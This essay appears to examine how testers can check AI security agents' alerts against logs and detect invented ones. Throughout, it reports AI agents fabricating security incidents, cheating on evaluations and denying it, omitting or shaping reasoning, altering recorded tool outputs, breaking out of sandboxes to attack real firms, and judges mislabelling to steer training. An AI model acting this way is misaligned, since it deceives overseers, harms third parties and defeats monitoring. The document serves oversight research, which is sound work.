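If the log has lost some tool outputs, a reader who finds no support for an alert has learned less than it may seem. Suppose that before searching, the reader thinks it equally likely that the agent did or did not receive an output supporting its alert. Suppose also that the log preserves a random share r of all outputs, and that the support would have been in just one of them. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the agent did receive such an output is

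(1 − r) / (2 − r).

Suppose an alert reported by an agent has a one in two chance of being real, and it does not appear in the log. The chance that it is real falls to about 1% if the log preserves 99% of the outputs, but only to one in three if the log preserves half of them. Absence from an incomplete log therefore does not prove that the alert was invented, and the right label is "uncheckable".

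In practice, text is rarely lost from logs at random. Software tends to shorten the longest outputs, which are also the most likely to contain a single odd line that the reader needs to find.

The log can also differ from what the agent received. For example, a harness may store all of a long output but pass only the first hundred lines to the model. A reader who finds a login at 03:12 on line 140 may then accept an alert for which the agent had no basis. If the log instead contains only a shortened copy of an output that the agent received in full, the reader may call a well-founded alert invented. Testers should keep both versions, or at least record where the harness cut the output.

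A reader can sometimes show that an alert is false even when the log is incomplete. If an agent reports a login at 03:12, but the testers' copy of the login record covers that night and has no entry at that time, then nobody logged in, even if other parts of the log are missing. The agent may still not have invented the alert, because it may have received a faulty output that listed the login.

### Unplanted intruders, relayed summaries and forged lines

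A list of planted incidents can confirm an alert but can't refute one, because suspicious events that nobody planted can also occur. Any server that can be reached from the open internet will receive login attempts from strangers, and tests can contaminate one another. In UK AISI's July 2026 test, later agents found accounts that an earlier agent had created. Nobody had planted those accounts, but an agent that reported them as suspicious would have been right. When an alert describes something that isn't on the list, the reader has to check the independent records, and if they confirm the event, the testers have a real security problem.

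Responsibility is harder to assign when one model summarizes the evidence and another files the alert. If the summary includes a login at 03:12 that isn't in the record, the second model's alert is supported by the input it received. The first model invented the login, so the claim check has to cover the summary too. Such errors are apparently common. *DeepFaith* (2026), which proposes a system for writing incident reports, cites work by Kramer and colleagues in which fully automatic incident summaries often left out key details and introduced factual errors. Summaries were more reliable when a person took part.

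Even an accurate summary of a log can leave out entries, so a reader who checks an alert only against the summary may find no support for claims that the full log supports.

Forged evidence can seem to support an alert until the reader traces where it came from. The message role shows that the agent wrote a fake terminal listing itself, but it doesn't reveal a false line that the agent wrote into a file and later read back. To find such a line, the reader can search the earlier tool calls for changes to the file, then compare the file with the copy that the agent couldn't access. If the line is missing from the copy and no recorded call wrote it, either something else changed the file or the log is incomplete.

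An alert can also describe a real event but add invented detail. Suppose the testers planted the login and the theft, and the agent reports both but adds that the intruder emailed the data to a competitor. This alert is scenario-true with an invented detail. Scoring it by the percentage of its claims that are supported would hide that the agent was right about the central event. The reader should record the invented detail separately, since the company might accuse the competitor because of it.

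### Alerts with their evidence attached

Checking an alert's claims is much quicker if the alert identifies the evidence for each one. *Holmes* (2026), a design for an agent that investigates floods of hostile network traffic, requires this. The agent may use only the evidence supplied with its instructions, and each item it lists as key evidence must include at least one string copied word for word from that evidence. A program can check almost instantly whether the string appears there. The invented alert about the server would fail if the agent had to quote a line for its central claim, because none of the four lines mentions 03:12.

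But a genuine quotation doesn't show that the conclusion follows from it. The misread alert could quote the successful login accurately and still be wrong about who logged in. *Holmes* tries to limit such errors by requiring the agent to describe the structure of the traffic before it names a type of attack.

A missing citation is only weak evidence of invention. *APTInvestBench* (2026) tested eleven models on investigating network intrusions, under seven conditions that varied which machine records were available. On average, the models gathered enough evidence for 44.3% of the attack actions that the records could reveal, but their formal citations supported only 25.0%. If an agent reported an action after gathering enough evidence for it but cited too little of that evidence, a reader who checked only the citations would wrongly call the claim unsupported. Step 2 therefore has to cover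 the whole log.

Finding evidence and citing it also seem to be separate abilities. In the same benchmark, the coding agent Codex gathered more evidence than a simpler reference agent, but the reference agent cited a larger share of the evidence it found and had better citation coverage.

Some designs check an alert's claims before anyone reads it. *Evidence-First Retrieval Augmented Generation with Claim Repair* (2026) applies this approach to security operations, verifying claims and relinking them to evidence. Such repair should improve the alerts that people receive, but the unrepaired draft matters more for a test because the repaired alert may show no sign of what the agent invented.

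### What security research measures

Few studies of security agents report how often the agents make unsupported claims. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 100 peer-reviewed papers published between January 2023 and March 2026, and lists hallucination rate as a measure in 11% of them. Its definition covers unsupported claims, fabricated evidence, invalid explanations of vulnerabilities and inconsistent reasoning about security, so the rate would include muddled explanations of real flaws as well as invented alerts.

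Even 11% may be too high, because for RepoAudit, one of the eleven systems, Nie and colleagues describe a way to prevent hallucinations, not a rate. RepoAudit searches whole code repositories for flaws, at an average cost of $2.54 per project. Before it accepts a bug report, a validator checks whether data can move through the program as the report claims and whether all the conditions for reaching the flaw can hold at once. This is close to a claim check for code. Server logs don't allow such an exact test, because nothing determines who logs in at a given time the way code determines what a program can do.

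The most impressive figure in the survey is Cognitive SOC's hallucination rate of 0.1% on 1,000 alerts. Cognitive SOC is a 2025 system by Sheikhi, Kostakos and Lovén for security operations centres, where analysts investigate alerts. Its agents gather evidence about an alert and write an account that cites the evidence for its statements. The analyst reads this account and still decides how to respond.

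The survey's discussion of this figure doesn't explain how Sheikhi and colleagues defined a hallucination or who labelled the accounts, and the meaning of the figure depends on both. If they counted alerts, 0.1% is a single alert, and the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. If they counted statements, and each account contained ten, 0.1% is ten false statements, in as many as ten alerts. If they defined a hallucination as any statement without a citation, a system could score well just by adding a citation to every statement, even if some of the citations don't support the statements.

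The system also starts with existing alerts, so its rate can't show how often it would invent an incident from a record that contains none.

The same limit applies to studies of triage, the first decision about whether to close an alert or pursue it. *SIR-Bench* (2026) tested an agent on 475 real incidents and 319 false alarms. The agent recognised 97.1% of the real incidents but wrongly accepted 85 of the false alarms (26.6%). It rejected the other 73.4%, which is within the 70% to 80% range that the paper gives for experienced human analysts. For brute-force attacks, in which someone tries many passwords, it recognised 99.3% of the real incidents but rejected only 61.0% of the false alarms. The morning with the mistyped password would be a false alarm of this kind.

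Those errors are evidence about misread alerts, because the agent had a real alert to interpret. The triage score covers only the agent's verdict, so an agent could correctly identify an attack, support its verdict with an event that never happened, and still get full marks.

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) introduces a benchmark that is better suited to checking an agent's claims. The agent starts with one alert and must search a live store of security records for evidence, whereas an earlier benchmark, SIABench, gave the agent a preselected file of network traffic. The agent's searches should show whether it looked for evidence of a theft before reporting one. The underlying datasets also include annotations of the attacks, so the reader has an account of events that doesn't depend on the agent.

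### Which records to keep

An alert can be checked against records only if someone has kept them. Ezell and colleagues recommend that agent developers and the companies that deploy agents store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the software around it. That software includes filters and the code that passes tool results to the model, so its records can show that a tool result was shortened. The log should also include timestamps and identifiers for the session and the model version.

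For each tool, Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the calls that the agent made or attempted, the information it received, any errors and their causes, and how the agent gained access, for example with the user's login details or through an account it created itself. The access record is especially useful in step 4, because if the agent had created an account on the server, a reader could recognise its activity in the login record and not mistake it for an intruder's.

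Investigators who want to rerun the task need the exact model version and settings such as the random seed. A rerun can't show what the agent received the first time. But if the agent sees the same four harmless lines in twenty reruns and reports a theft in several, a tool output missing from the log becomes a less likely explanation for the original alert.

Full logs contain private data and cost money to store. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default storage period that developers can extend if an investigation needs more time, with longer storage where incidents are more likely or could do more harm. They give the example of Anthropic, which in 2025 kept data for 30 days by default and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Approved customers could also arrange for the company to store nothing unless the law required it.

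Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police 72 days after the agent sent it, so a log kept for only thirty days would have been deleted by then. The run was one of Anthropic's own tests, and the company evidently still had the transcript.

People outside a company rarely see a full log, because public incident reports may have to leave out private information. A related problem arose with EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that let an email with hidden instructions extract confidential data. According to Ezell and colleagues, the public advisories describe what happened but leave out the information that would show why the assistant complied. Similarly, an excerpt in a published account of a false alert can show what the agent claimed, but not whether anything elsewhere in the run supported it.

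### Model judges and single logs

One run can contain thousands of messages, so testers often use a model judge to read them. To check a claim, the judge, like a careful person, needs the complete log with its message roles, the task instructions, the independent records, the list of planted incidents and definitions of the four labels. A judge that receives only the alert can assess whether a story such as a theft at 03:12 is plausible, but not whether it happened.

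When the judge labels a claim "supported", it should identify the message and quote the exact words that support it. A program can then confirm that the quotation exists and comes from a tool output. A program can't check the label "unsupported" this way, because that label means that nothing in the entire log supports the claim. If the log is too long to read in one pass, the judge has to read every part of it before testers can accept that label.

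Testers should probably withhold the agent's chain of thought from the judge during this check. The reasoning can make a claim sound well founded, but it can't support the claim because the agent wrote it. Testers should also avoid telling the judge the consequences of its labels. In the experiment by Lynch and colleagues, two Claude judges usually gave a wrong label when they knew that developers would use the correct one to train refusals away.

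Two people can measure a judge's accuracy by labelling the same claims independently, settling their disagreements and comparing the judge's labels with the agreed ones. The percentage of matching labels is a poor measure when most claims are supported. Suppose the people find 20 unsupported claims among 200. The judge also marks 20 as unsupported, but only 10 of those are among the 20 the people found. The judge's labels match on 180 claims, or 90%, although it missed half of the unsupported ones. A judge that labelled every claim supported would also reach 90%.

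Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic for agreement between two readers, corrects for matches that would occur by chance. It is

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where p₀ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if both readers had assigned their labels at random in the same proportions. In the example, pₑ is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.82, so the first judge's kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44. The judge that calls everything supported scores 0, and perfect agreement scores 1.

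Testers should also calculate kappa between the two people, using the labels they gave before settling their disagreements. People may differ over how to split an alert into claims or whether a vague line supports a claim. A kappa of 0.44 looks poor if the two people reached 0.9 with each other, but much less so if they reached only 0.5.

A judge's mistake is harder to catch when it labels an invented claim as supported, because nobody has an obvious reason to look again. If it labels a supported claim as unsupported, a person who investigates may find the evidence and correct the label. In the joint government exercise, the model that scanned logs for invented solutions missed some and flagged others that weren't invented. Testers should therefore have people recheck a random sample of the claims that the judge labels as supported.

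## Whether a log can show that the model knew

A claim check can prove that nobody logged in to the server at 03:12, but not why the agent reported a login. The agent may have confused this server with another one, or training may have left it with a habit of supplying findings. The alert is a knowing fabrication only if the agent had worked out that nothing happened and reported a theft anyway.

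"Knew" here means only that the model represented the alert as false when writing it. A log contains the model's input and output text, so any evidence it provides of what the model represented is indirect.

### Ranking the evidence

The strength of evidence depends on how much more often it appears when an agent knew than when it didn't. Suppose 30% of agents that know their alert is false admit it in their reasoning, while 1% of agents that don't know write something that looks like an admission. A reader who starts at even odds and finds an admission should then be about 97% confident that the agent knew. A reader who finds none should still put the chance at about 41%, because 70% of agents that know make no admission.

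Those figures are invented, but the imbalance remains whenever agents often leave such things unwritten. The table ranks five kinds of evidence, strongest first.

| Evidence | Example on the server | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning before the alert that admits the event did not happen | "Nothing happened. I will report a break-in." | The written reasoning did not produce the alert |
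| Private notes that differ from the report | The notes record a quiet night, but the alert reports a theft | The notes are old, or the agent no longer had them in view |
| A report that changes with the incentive | The agent reports more thefts when a theft would get it database access | A trained habit responds to the incentive |
| A contradicting output that the agent read before the alert | The four harmless lines | The agent overlooked or forgot them |
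| A retraction when questioned | "You are right, there was no login." | The agent is agreeing with the questioner |

An agent's private notes are among the stronger evidence of what it knew, because it may rely on them in its later work. If an agent reports a theft, writes "no action needed" in its notes and carries on as though the server were safe, its conduct fits the notes rather than the alert. Altering records after a challenge, as an agent did in UK AISI's July 2026 incident, is also evidence, but it may show only that the agent expected the records to cause trouble.

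Even a clear admission doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive anyone, because it may have thought the run was an exercise. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the episodes OpenAI analysed from real use of its coding agent, Codex.

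### What models wrote about their own cheating

The most useful figures on self-report and written reasoning concern cheating, a related behaviour. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) covers capture-the-flag puzzles in which the model has to stay within a defined scope. The institute counts an action as cheating if it takes a shortcut to the goal by going out of scope or breaking the rules. The label doesn't imply deceptive intent, and nobody prompted the models to cheat.

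Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026) confirms that the institute gave five models 475 runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates from the institute's charts. Claude Mythos Preview attempted to cheat in 7.8% of its runs, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.4 in 14.1%. In total, the models attempted to cheat in roughly 260 of 2,375 runs.

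A language model monitor searched the records for these attempts. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false positives and tested it on cheating that people had already found. The monitor may still have missed cases, so the institute treats the rates as lower bounds.

When UK AISI asked the models about their conduct, the models didn't consistently acknowledge the attempts, and they described them as wrong less than half the time. They often acknowledged an action but said it was allowed, which UK AISI says could reflect a genuine misunderstanding.

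That possibility limits what we can conclude from the result about false alerts. An agent can know what it did and still be mistaken about whether a rule allowed it. Agents might answer "Did anyone copy the database?" more accurately than "Did you cheat?", because it is a simpler question and the four lines of the login record leave little room for interpretation. But an honest answer would contradict the agent's own report, which might make the agent less likely to give one.

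The written reasoning often did not help either. The Decoder reports that Opus 4.7 produced no reasoning for the cheating step in 87% of cases, because the model sets the amount of reasoning for each action. Its cheating rate of 9.1% corresponds to about 43 runs, so if each case is one run, only about six include reasoning for that step. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. The institute left GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of this analysis because it lacked full access to their reasoning.

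In some runs, a model asked itself whether an action would count as cheating and then took it. This is closer to an admission, but wondering whether an action breaks a rule isn't the same as believing that it does. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, UK AISI found in a later test that GPT-6 Astra often recognised the scope of a simulated security task in its reasoning and still went beyond it. Astra did this substantially less when the testers added that anything not specifically listed was out of scope. Some of the apparently knowing violations may therefore have depended on a loose reading of the instructions.

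"Nothing happened. I will report a break-in" leaves no such room, which is why an admission of that kind heads the table.

### Reasoning that is missing or misleading

A model doesn't have to write down everything it works out. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening. One of its tests measures how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing any steps. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese-language report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the previous best was about six minutes.

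Reading four lines about a mistyped password is much easier than that. A current model could probably conclude that there was no theft without writing anything, so the lack of an admission isn't evidence that it didn't know.

Models have also become better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. Financial Express reports that when OpenAI instructed models to modify their reasoning in specified ways, Astra complied in 60.9% of cases for texts of 750 to 1,250 tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI told Astra that its reasoning was being monitored, the model sometimes wrote substantially less. These tests measure what models can do, but most agents that file an alert have no instruction to hide anything. UK AISI tested the same ability and found that even recent models struggle to keep omitting content from their reasoning over tens of thousands of words. It gives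 no figure for how often models omit such content in ordinary use.

Even when a log includes the model's reasoning, that reasoning can be misleading. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers gave models hints about test answers. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded wrong answers that followed the hints, and the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

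An agent on the server could write something similar: "The record has no entries before 08:40, so an intruder must have deleted them." A reader who saw that sentence in the log would probably call the alert an honest misreading, even if the agent had decided to report a break-in for another reason.

But leaving out an influence doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava showed in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without appearing in them. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed for not mentioning the hint were faithful by other measures. An explicit admission is still strong evidence that the model knew, because it's hard to see why an agent that believed in the theft would write that nothing happened.

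The reasoning can also persuade its reader. AI agents are now typically monitored by other agents that read their actions and reasoning, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In one of the institute's simulations, GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19% of the records in which GPT-6 Astra had committed a violation, and 51% when the full reasoning was added. Exame notes that OpenAI's system card reports this result without giving the number of records or explaining why the monitor did worse, and that in other published tests the reasoning helped monitors find problems. Still, the result is another reason to keep the reasoning out of the claim check.

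OpenAI says it is investigating methods that monitor a model's internal activity directly. These might eventually provide better evidence of what a model represented, but an ordinary log doesn't record that activity.

### A retraction can be as ungrounded as the claim

Testers could ask an agent whether its alert was true. *When AI memory, simulation and provenance collide* (Arjun, 2026) describes a cybersecurity engineer's attempt to do this with AI Fiesta, a chat application that shows answers from several models. Over a series of questions, the models had produced incident records, private network addresses, entries about changed passwords and other security data, none of which Arjun had supplied.

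Arjun then asked whether the items were real. One response labelled several of them "REAL" and attributed them to named files, while another model's response described the same kinds of values as synthetic. When Arjun asked for the full contents of the named files, the first model's response instead described the values as simulated and the files as absent from its available context.

The exchange contains no independent record of what the application had retrieved, so it can't establish that the model's retraction was a confession. The model said that the files existed and later that they didn't, and it gave no more evidence for the second statement than for the first. The second is more plausible because Arjun knew the data had never been supplied, but the model's change of answer is not itself evidence for it. A sceptical question may have prompted the retraction, just as earlier questions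 had prompted the data.

This is one person's test of a chat application, so it can't show how often agents behave this way. But testers could find out how informative a retraction is by challenging true and invented alerts in the same words. If an agent withdraws both about equally often, it is mostly agreeing with the questioner.

A retraction also may not show that the agent knew the alert was false when it sent it. If the engineer asks about the 03:12 login and the agent rereads the record before admitting that there was none, it may have discovered the mistake only then. A retraction would be better evidence if it included a detail that the engineer hadn't suggested and that the log confirmed. For example, the agent might say that it had wanted access to the customer database for the sales report, and the log might show two failed attempts to open that database before the alert.

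### Changing one cause and running the task again

A single log also can't show what the agent would have done in different circumstances. Testers can investigate this with a controlled replication, in which they keep the evidence fixed, change one suspected cause and run both versions many times. If the agent invents an alert much more often in one version, the changed feature is probably responsible.

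*Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to publicly reported agent incidents. Its system, ROGUE-AI, uses language models to collect reports, check them against more detailed sources and rebuild the incidents offline. The system produced 108 replications of 96 incidents from 253 reports.

In one reported incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database in July 2025. According to the report, this happened because the agent's development work shared a database with the live site. Wang and colleagues therefore built one version of the scenario in which running the software's tests wipes the production data, and an otherwise identical control in which the tests use a temporary database. A program then inspects the final state of the database, because the agent's own account may be wrong.

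Five models ran each version three times. They caused the reported harm in 18% to 33% of the incident sessions, depending on the model, and in at most 1% of the control sessions. Wang and colleagues compared the two versions of each replication with an exact statistical test and corrected for the number of tests. The results supported the suspected cause in 32 replications. In another 23, the harm occurred but the difference was not statistically significant. The models caused no harm in 51, and two had no control.

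The method is sound, but the paper's headline figure, that ROGUE-AI reproduced the harm in 89% of replications, is weaker evidence about causes than the 32 that passed the test. The 89% includes 23 replications in which only older or weaker models caused the harm and 16 that succeeded in later rounds, after changes such as more turns or a missing product detail. But in five of the 32, the control differed from the incident version in more than the suspected cause.

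Three runs per model can also give a poor estimate of a rate. In a replication of unauthorised wiki edits, GPT-5.6-luna caused harm in one of three sessions at first and in 12 of 30 when Wang and colleagues repeated the test.

In the same study, two of the models produced 164 harmful sessions. The agent had already read a tool output that revealed the danger in 64 of them, but it didn't name the danger before acting in any of the 164. An experiment with added notes is evidence against the general explanation that the models understood the danger and kept quiet. When a note stated only the relevant fact, the harm rate was still 58% to 82%. When the note also stated the consequence, such as that the tests would wipe the production data, harm fell to 1 session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the others. Evidently an agent could read a fact without drawing the conclusion from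 it, which is why a contradicting output ranks low in the table.

Wang and colleagues describe no invented security alert. Their nearest category, fabrication, covers false facts, policies or results that someone relied on. It contains six incidents, including one in which a customer-support agent invented a login policy. They built four replications in this category. GPT-5.6-sol repeated the harm in 19% of sessions and Sonnet 4.6 in 20%, while the other three models never did. These rates are very uncertain because there were so few sessions.

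In their final messages, agents also often omitted or denied harm they had caused. Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 77 of 136 harmful sessions, and GPT-5.6-luna in 18 of 49. But an agent that hasn't noticed that it deleted something will also report that all went well, so these counts can't be used to measure how often the models lied.

### A worked example with an incentive

The same method could test whether an incentive causes the false alert on the server. In one version, the agent is told that if it reports a break-in, it will get temporary access to the customer database, which it needs for its sales report. In the other, it is told in a sentence of equal length that the engineer will read any report on Monday. Both versions use the same model, tools and four harmless lines, and each runs 40 times.

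Suppose the agent files a false alert in 12 of the 40 runs with the incentive (30%) and in 3 of the 40 without it (7.5%). The difference is 22.5 percentage points. An approximate 95% interval is

0.225 ± 1.96 × √(0.30 × 0.70/40 + 0.075 × 0.925/40) = 0.225 ± 0.164,

or about 6 to 39 points. If the incentive had no effect, chance would produce a split at least this lopsided in the same direction about 1% of the time. The result is good evidence that the incentive increases false alerts for this model on this task, though the size of the increase is uncertain.

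The result doesn't show that the incentive caused all 12. About three would probably have happened anyway, and the totals don't show which ones. The result also may not hold for other models. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 security tasks under three sets of instructions. The strictest warning against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5% overall, but for four of the models, a warning increased cheating.

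The totals also don't show that the agent knew its alerts were false. It may have planned to get access by reporting a theft that it knew hadn't happened. The offer of access may instead have triggered a trained habit, without any such plan. Or the mention of a break-in and a reward may have made the agent read the four lines less carefully. All three explanations predict more alerts with the incentive. If five of the 12 logs contain a clear admission, the reader can call those five knowing fabrications but can only call the other seven "invented".

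Testers could get closer to an answer by borrowing another technique from Wang and colleagues, who cut harmful sessions just before the harmful step and had the model choose that step again five times. They could cut each of the 12 server runs just before the alert. In some continuations, they would let the agent go on as before. In others, they would first ask it what the login record shows for 03:12 and make clear that nothing depends on the answer.

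If the agent nearly always answers "no login" when asked before it writes the alert, but reports the theft when it isn't asked, it hasn't forgotten the record or lost the ability to read it. That wouldn't prove that it was using the correct answer as it wrote the alert. But it would be better evidence than a retraction that the agent knew, because the agent answers before it has an alert to defend or withdraw.

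## Finding invented alerts among many thousands of runs

A claim check or a rerun starts from an alert somebody has already noticed. Backlund and Petersson had a few dozen runs of their vending machine to look through, but a large laboratory has hundreds of thousands, and nobody will read most of them. Whether anyone notices an invented alert depends on what the laboratory searches for. In 2026 the largest searches were for break-ins and cheating.

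### How laboratories search their logs

The simplest method is a filter, a program that picks out every log containing a certain word, address or kind of tool call. A search for "break-in" would miss "Someone logged in from an unknown address at 03:12", and in a collection of security exercises it would match many harmless runs because their instructions describe attacks. Filtering by tool call works better here. The agent emailed the false alert about the server to the engineer, so a list of every email the agents sent would include it. The list would still miss an alert that appeared only in an agent's final report.

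A model judge reads the log and answers a fixed question about it. It could catch an invented alert if asked whether the agent's claims are supported. A judge asked to look for hacking is unlikely to flag an email that makes a false claim. Some laboratories instead give a model search tools and let it choose which logs to open. This method handles unexpected wording better, but it is hard to tell afterwards what the model skipped.

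People then read the logs that these methods flag. They are well placed to do a full claim check, but only on those logs.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a live monitor that inspects an agent's actions during a run for aggressive probing of the test environment or unexpected internet access. When it flags an action, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic previously watched some high-risk evaluations live but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterward.

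The new monitor would probably let a false alert through, because sending an email with a permitted tool involves neither probing nor an unexpected connection. A monitor built to check alerts could compare the message with the login record while the server was still in the same state, which no later search can do. But in ordinary use, it would sometimes hold back a true warning.

### Anthropic's review of 141,006 runs

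On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Two days later, Anthropic started looking for similar events in its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the resulting review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The reviewers checked whether Claude had got online from environments that should have been sealed.

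They found three incidents within a day, involving six runs. All occurred in capture-the-flag exercises from one outside supplier, whose instructions said there was no internet access, although a configuration mistake had left it open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. An unreleased research model broke into a company's application and stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

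The agents in these cases were attacking, and nobody has suggested that they reported attacks by others, so none of the cases is a false alert. The review is relevant as a test of how well a laboratory can find rare behavior in its own logs, and the results were mixed.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (9 September 2026) reports that the July scan missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. The company had wanted to disclose quickly and had relied on a model to search the collection. Staff found the missing set in August while assembling transcripts for METR.

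It contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abort the task, but a fault in the evaluation software prevented it from doing so. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, in which it also gained access to a third party's machine.

The January run went unnoticed for about seven months. The office of US Representative Casar had already objected in a letter to Anthropic that the earliest incident then known, from April, went undetected for roughly three months. The office also wrote that nothing in the company's response suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. This criticism of the monitoring at the time seems fair, since the review began only after another company's disclosure.

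The July scan failed because it didn't cover every log, and even a perfect judge can't find an alert in a log it isn't given. For the same reason, six runs in 141,006 (about 1 in 23,500) is a count from one hurried search and shouldn't be read as a rate. Anthropic's wording leaves unclear whether the missing set was part of the 141,006.

### The search of 481 million transcripts

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including training runs and the logs of sub-agents. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

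Finding all four incidents is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of how much the search would catch. A search that caught only 47% of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. Anthropic also already knew about the four incidents when it designed the search.

The first scan would be a poor way to start looking for invented alerts, because an agent in a properly sealed environment can invent a theft without any web address appearing in its log. Some false alerts might pass the scan by chance, since login records often list internet addresses, but the second stage would then have to identify a false report while looking for unauthorised access. Conduct milder than a break-in could also be left out of the published result. Anthropic found the false tip to the Philadelphia police only after it had published the results of this search.

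Anthropic also tested its monitors on the incidents, and the new live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The classifiers that screen cyber requests to its released models would have blocked each of the first three incidents, but they triggered within the first 7,000 tokens, probably because the instructions described an attack exercise. They would presumably have stopped a harmless run of the same exercise just as quickly, and Anthropic doesn't use them in cyber evaluations because they flag so much. Two other monitors would each have missed one incident, in one case because the monitor relied on the model's reasoning that nothing real was at stake.

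Interpreting the runs took much longer than finding them. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, largely because Claude had written that its surroundings were simulated. Nearly seven weeks after finding the runs, Anthropic concluded that Claude's reasoning had been biased towards that belief, and that the company should not have made such strong claims based on Claude's statements alone. A laboratory that found an invented alert could make the same mistake by accepting the agent's explanation of it.

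### Six days with the Hugging Face transcripts

Wijk and colleagues, who work at METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits investigating the Hugging Face attack. They knew roughly what had happened and had to reconstruct the details from over 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board, and from about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long.

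The first set of about 285 transcripts, which came from a search for signs of the intrusion, was also incomplete. When the investigators traced a random sample of messages back to their senders, most of the relevant activity appeared to be missing. OpenAI later checked and estimated that they had roughly 30% of it. For the third visit, OpenAI selected 1,196 transcripts with a simple text search for the message board.

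The investigators repeated the check on the larger collection. Of 100 randomly chosen messages, an AI agent traced 93 to the exact action that sent them, probably identified the sender of another six, and could not identify the sender of the last one. The check needs a second record to sample from, in this case the message board. Testers looking for invented alerts could likewise sample the email server's list of sent messages and see whether each email appears in a transcript they have searched.

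OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. In each of twelve sweeps, it searched all the transcripts for one kind of behaviour, listed the relevant entries and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Another agent read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up its conclusions. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators only spot-checked their work.

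The closest thing to a published search for security alerts is a sweep for agents that tried, or considered trying, to warn people about cheating or hacking by other agents. It returned ten hits, of which the investigators thought three to six were genuine. In all of the genuine cases, the agent considered a warning but didn't send one. The sweep was looking for warnings about real misconduct, but it might well have also caught an agent that had emailed somebody about an imaginary attack. The result is therefore weak evidence that invented alerts were rare in this collection, where the agents were mostly carrying out attacks themselves.

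Wijk and colleagues describe their AI readers as "often-unreliable". One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a draft figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. An open-ended search for interesting behaviour produced many claims that did not hold up. That last problem is relevant to the vending-machine runs, where Andon Labs asked a model to look for anything interesting.

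GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it described an agent's malicious contribution to a software project without making clear that the contribution was deceptive. A model with this habit could easily accept an invented break-in as real, because the agent would have reported it as fact.

GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents involved. The investigators noticed no specific lies in its analysis, but they were not confident that they would have detected any. They think a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of the errors. But they say the investigation would have been completely infeasible in the time available without AI.

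In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had altered the recorded results of some tool calls. The alterations the investigators saw were small, obvious tests, but they weaken the assumption that tool outputs come from the environment, which any check of an agent's claims relies on.

The work used about $400,000 of computing credits, or roughly $300 per transcript. Reading 141,006 runs at that price would cost about $43 million. The real cost would be far lower, because ordinary logs are much shorter and might need one sweep instead of twelve, but cost still helps explain why laboratories filter runs before reading them.

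### Why most flags would be false

Even a good judge returns mostly false flags when the behaviour is rare. Let b be the share of runs that contain an invented alert, s the share of those runs that the judge catches, and f the share of other runs that it wrongly flags. The precision, meaning the share of flagged runs that really contain an invented alert, is

bs / (bs + (1 − b)f).

Suppose 1 run in 10,000 contains an invented alert, and the judge catches 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others. These rates are assumptions, since nobody has published real ones. The table shows how many runs the judge would flag in a collection the size of Anthropic's, and how many would remain after a second check that keeps 90% of the true flags.

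| Stage | Runs with an invented alert | Runs without one | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 141,006 runs | 14 | 140,992 | Not applicable |
| Flagged by the judge | 13 | 1,410 | 0.9% |
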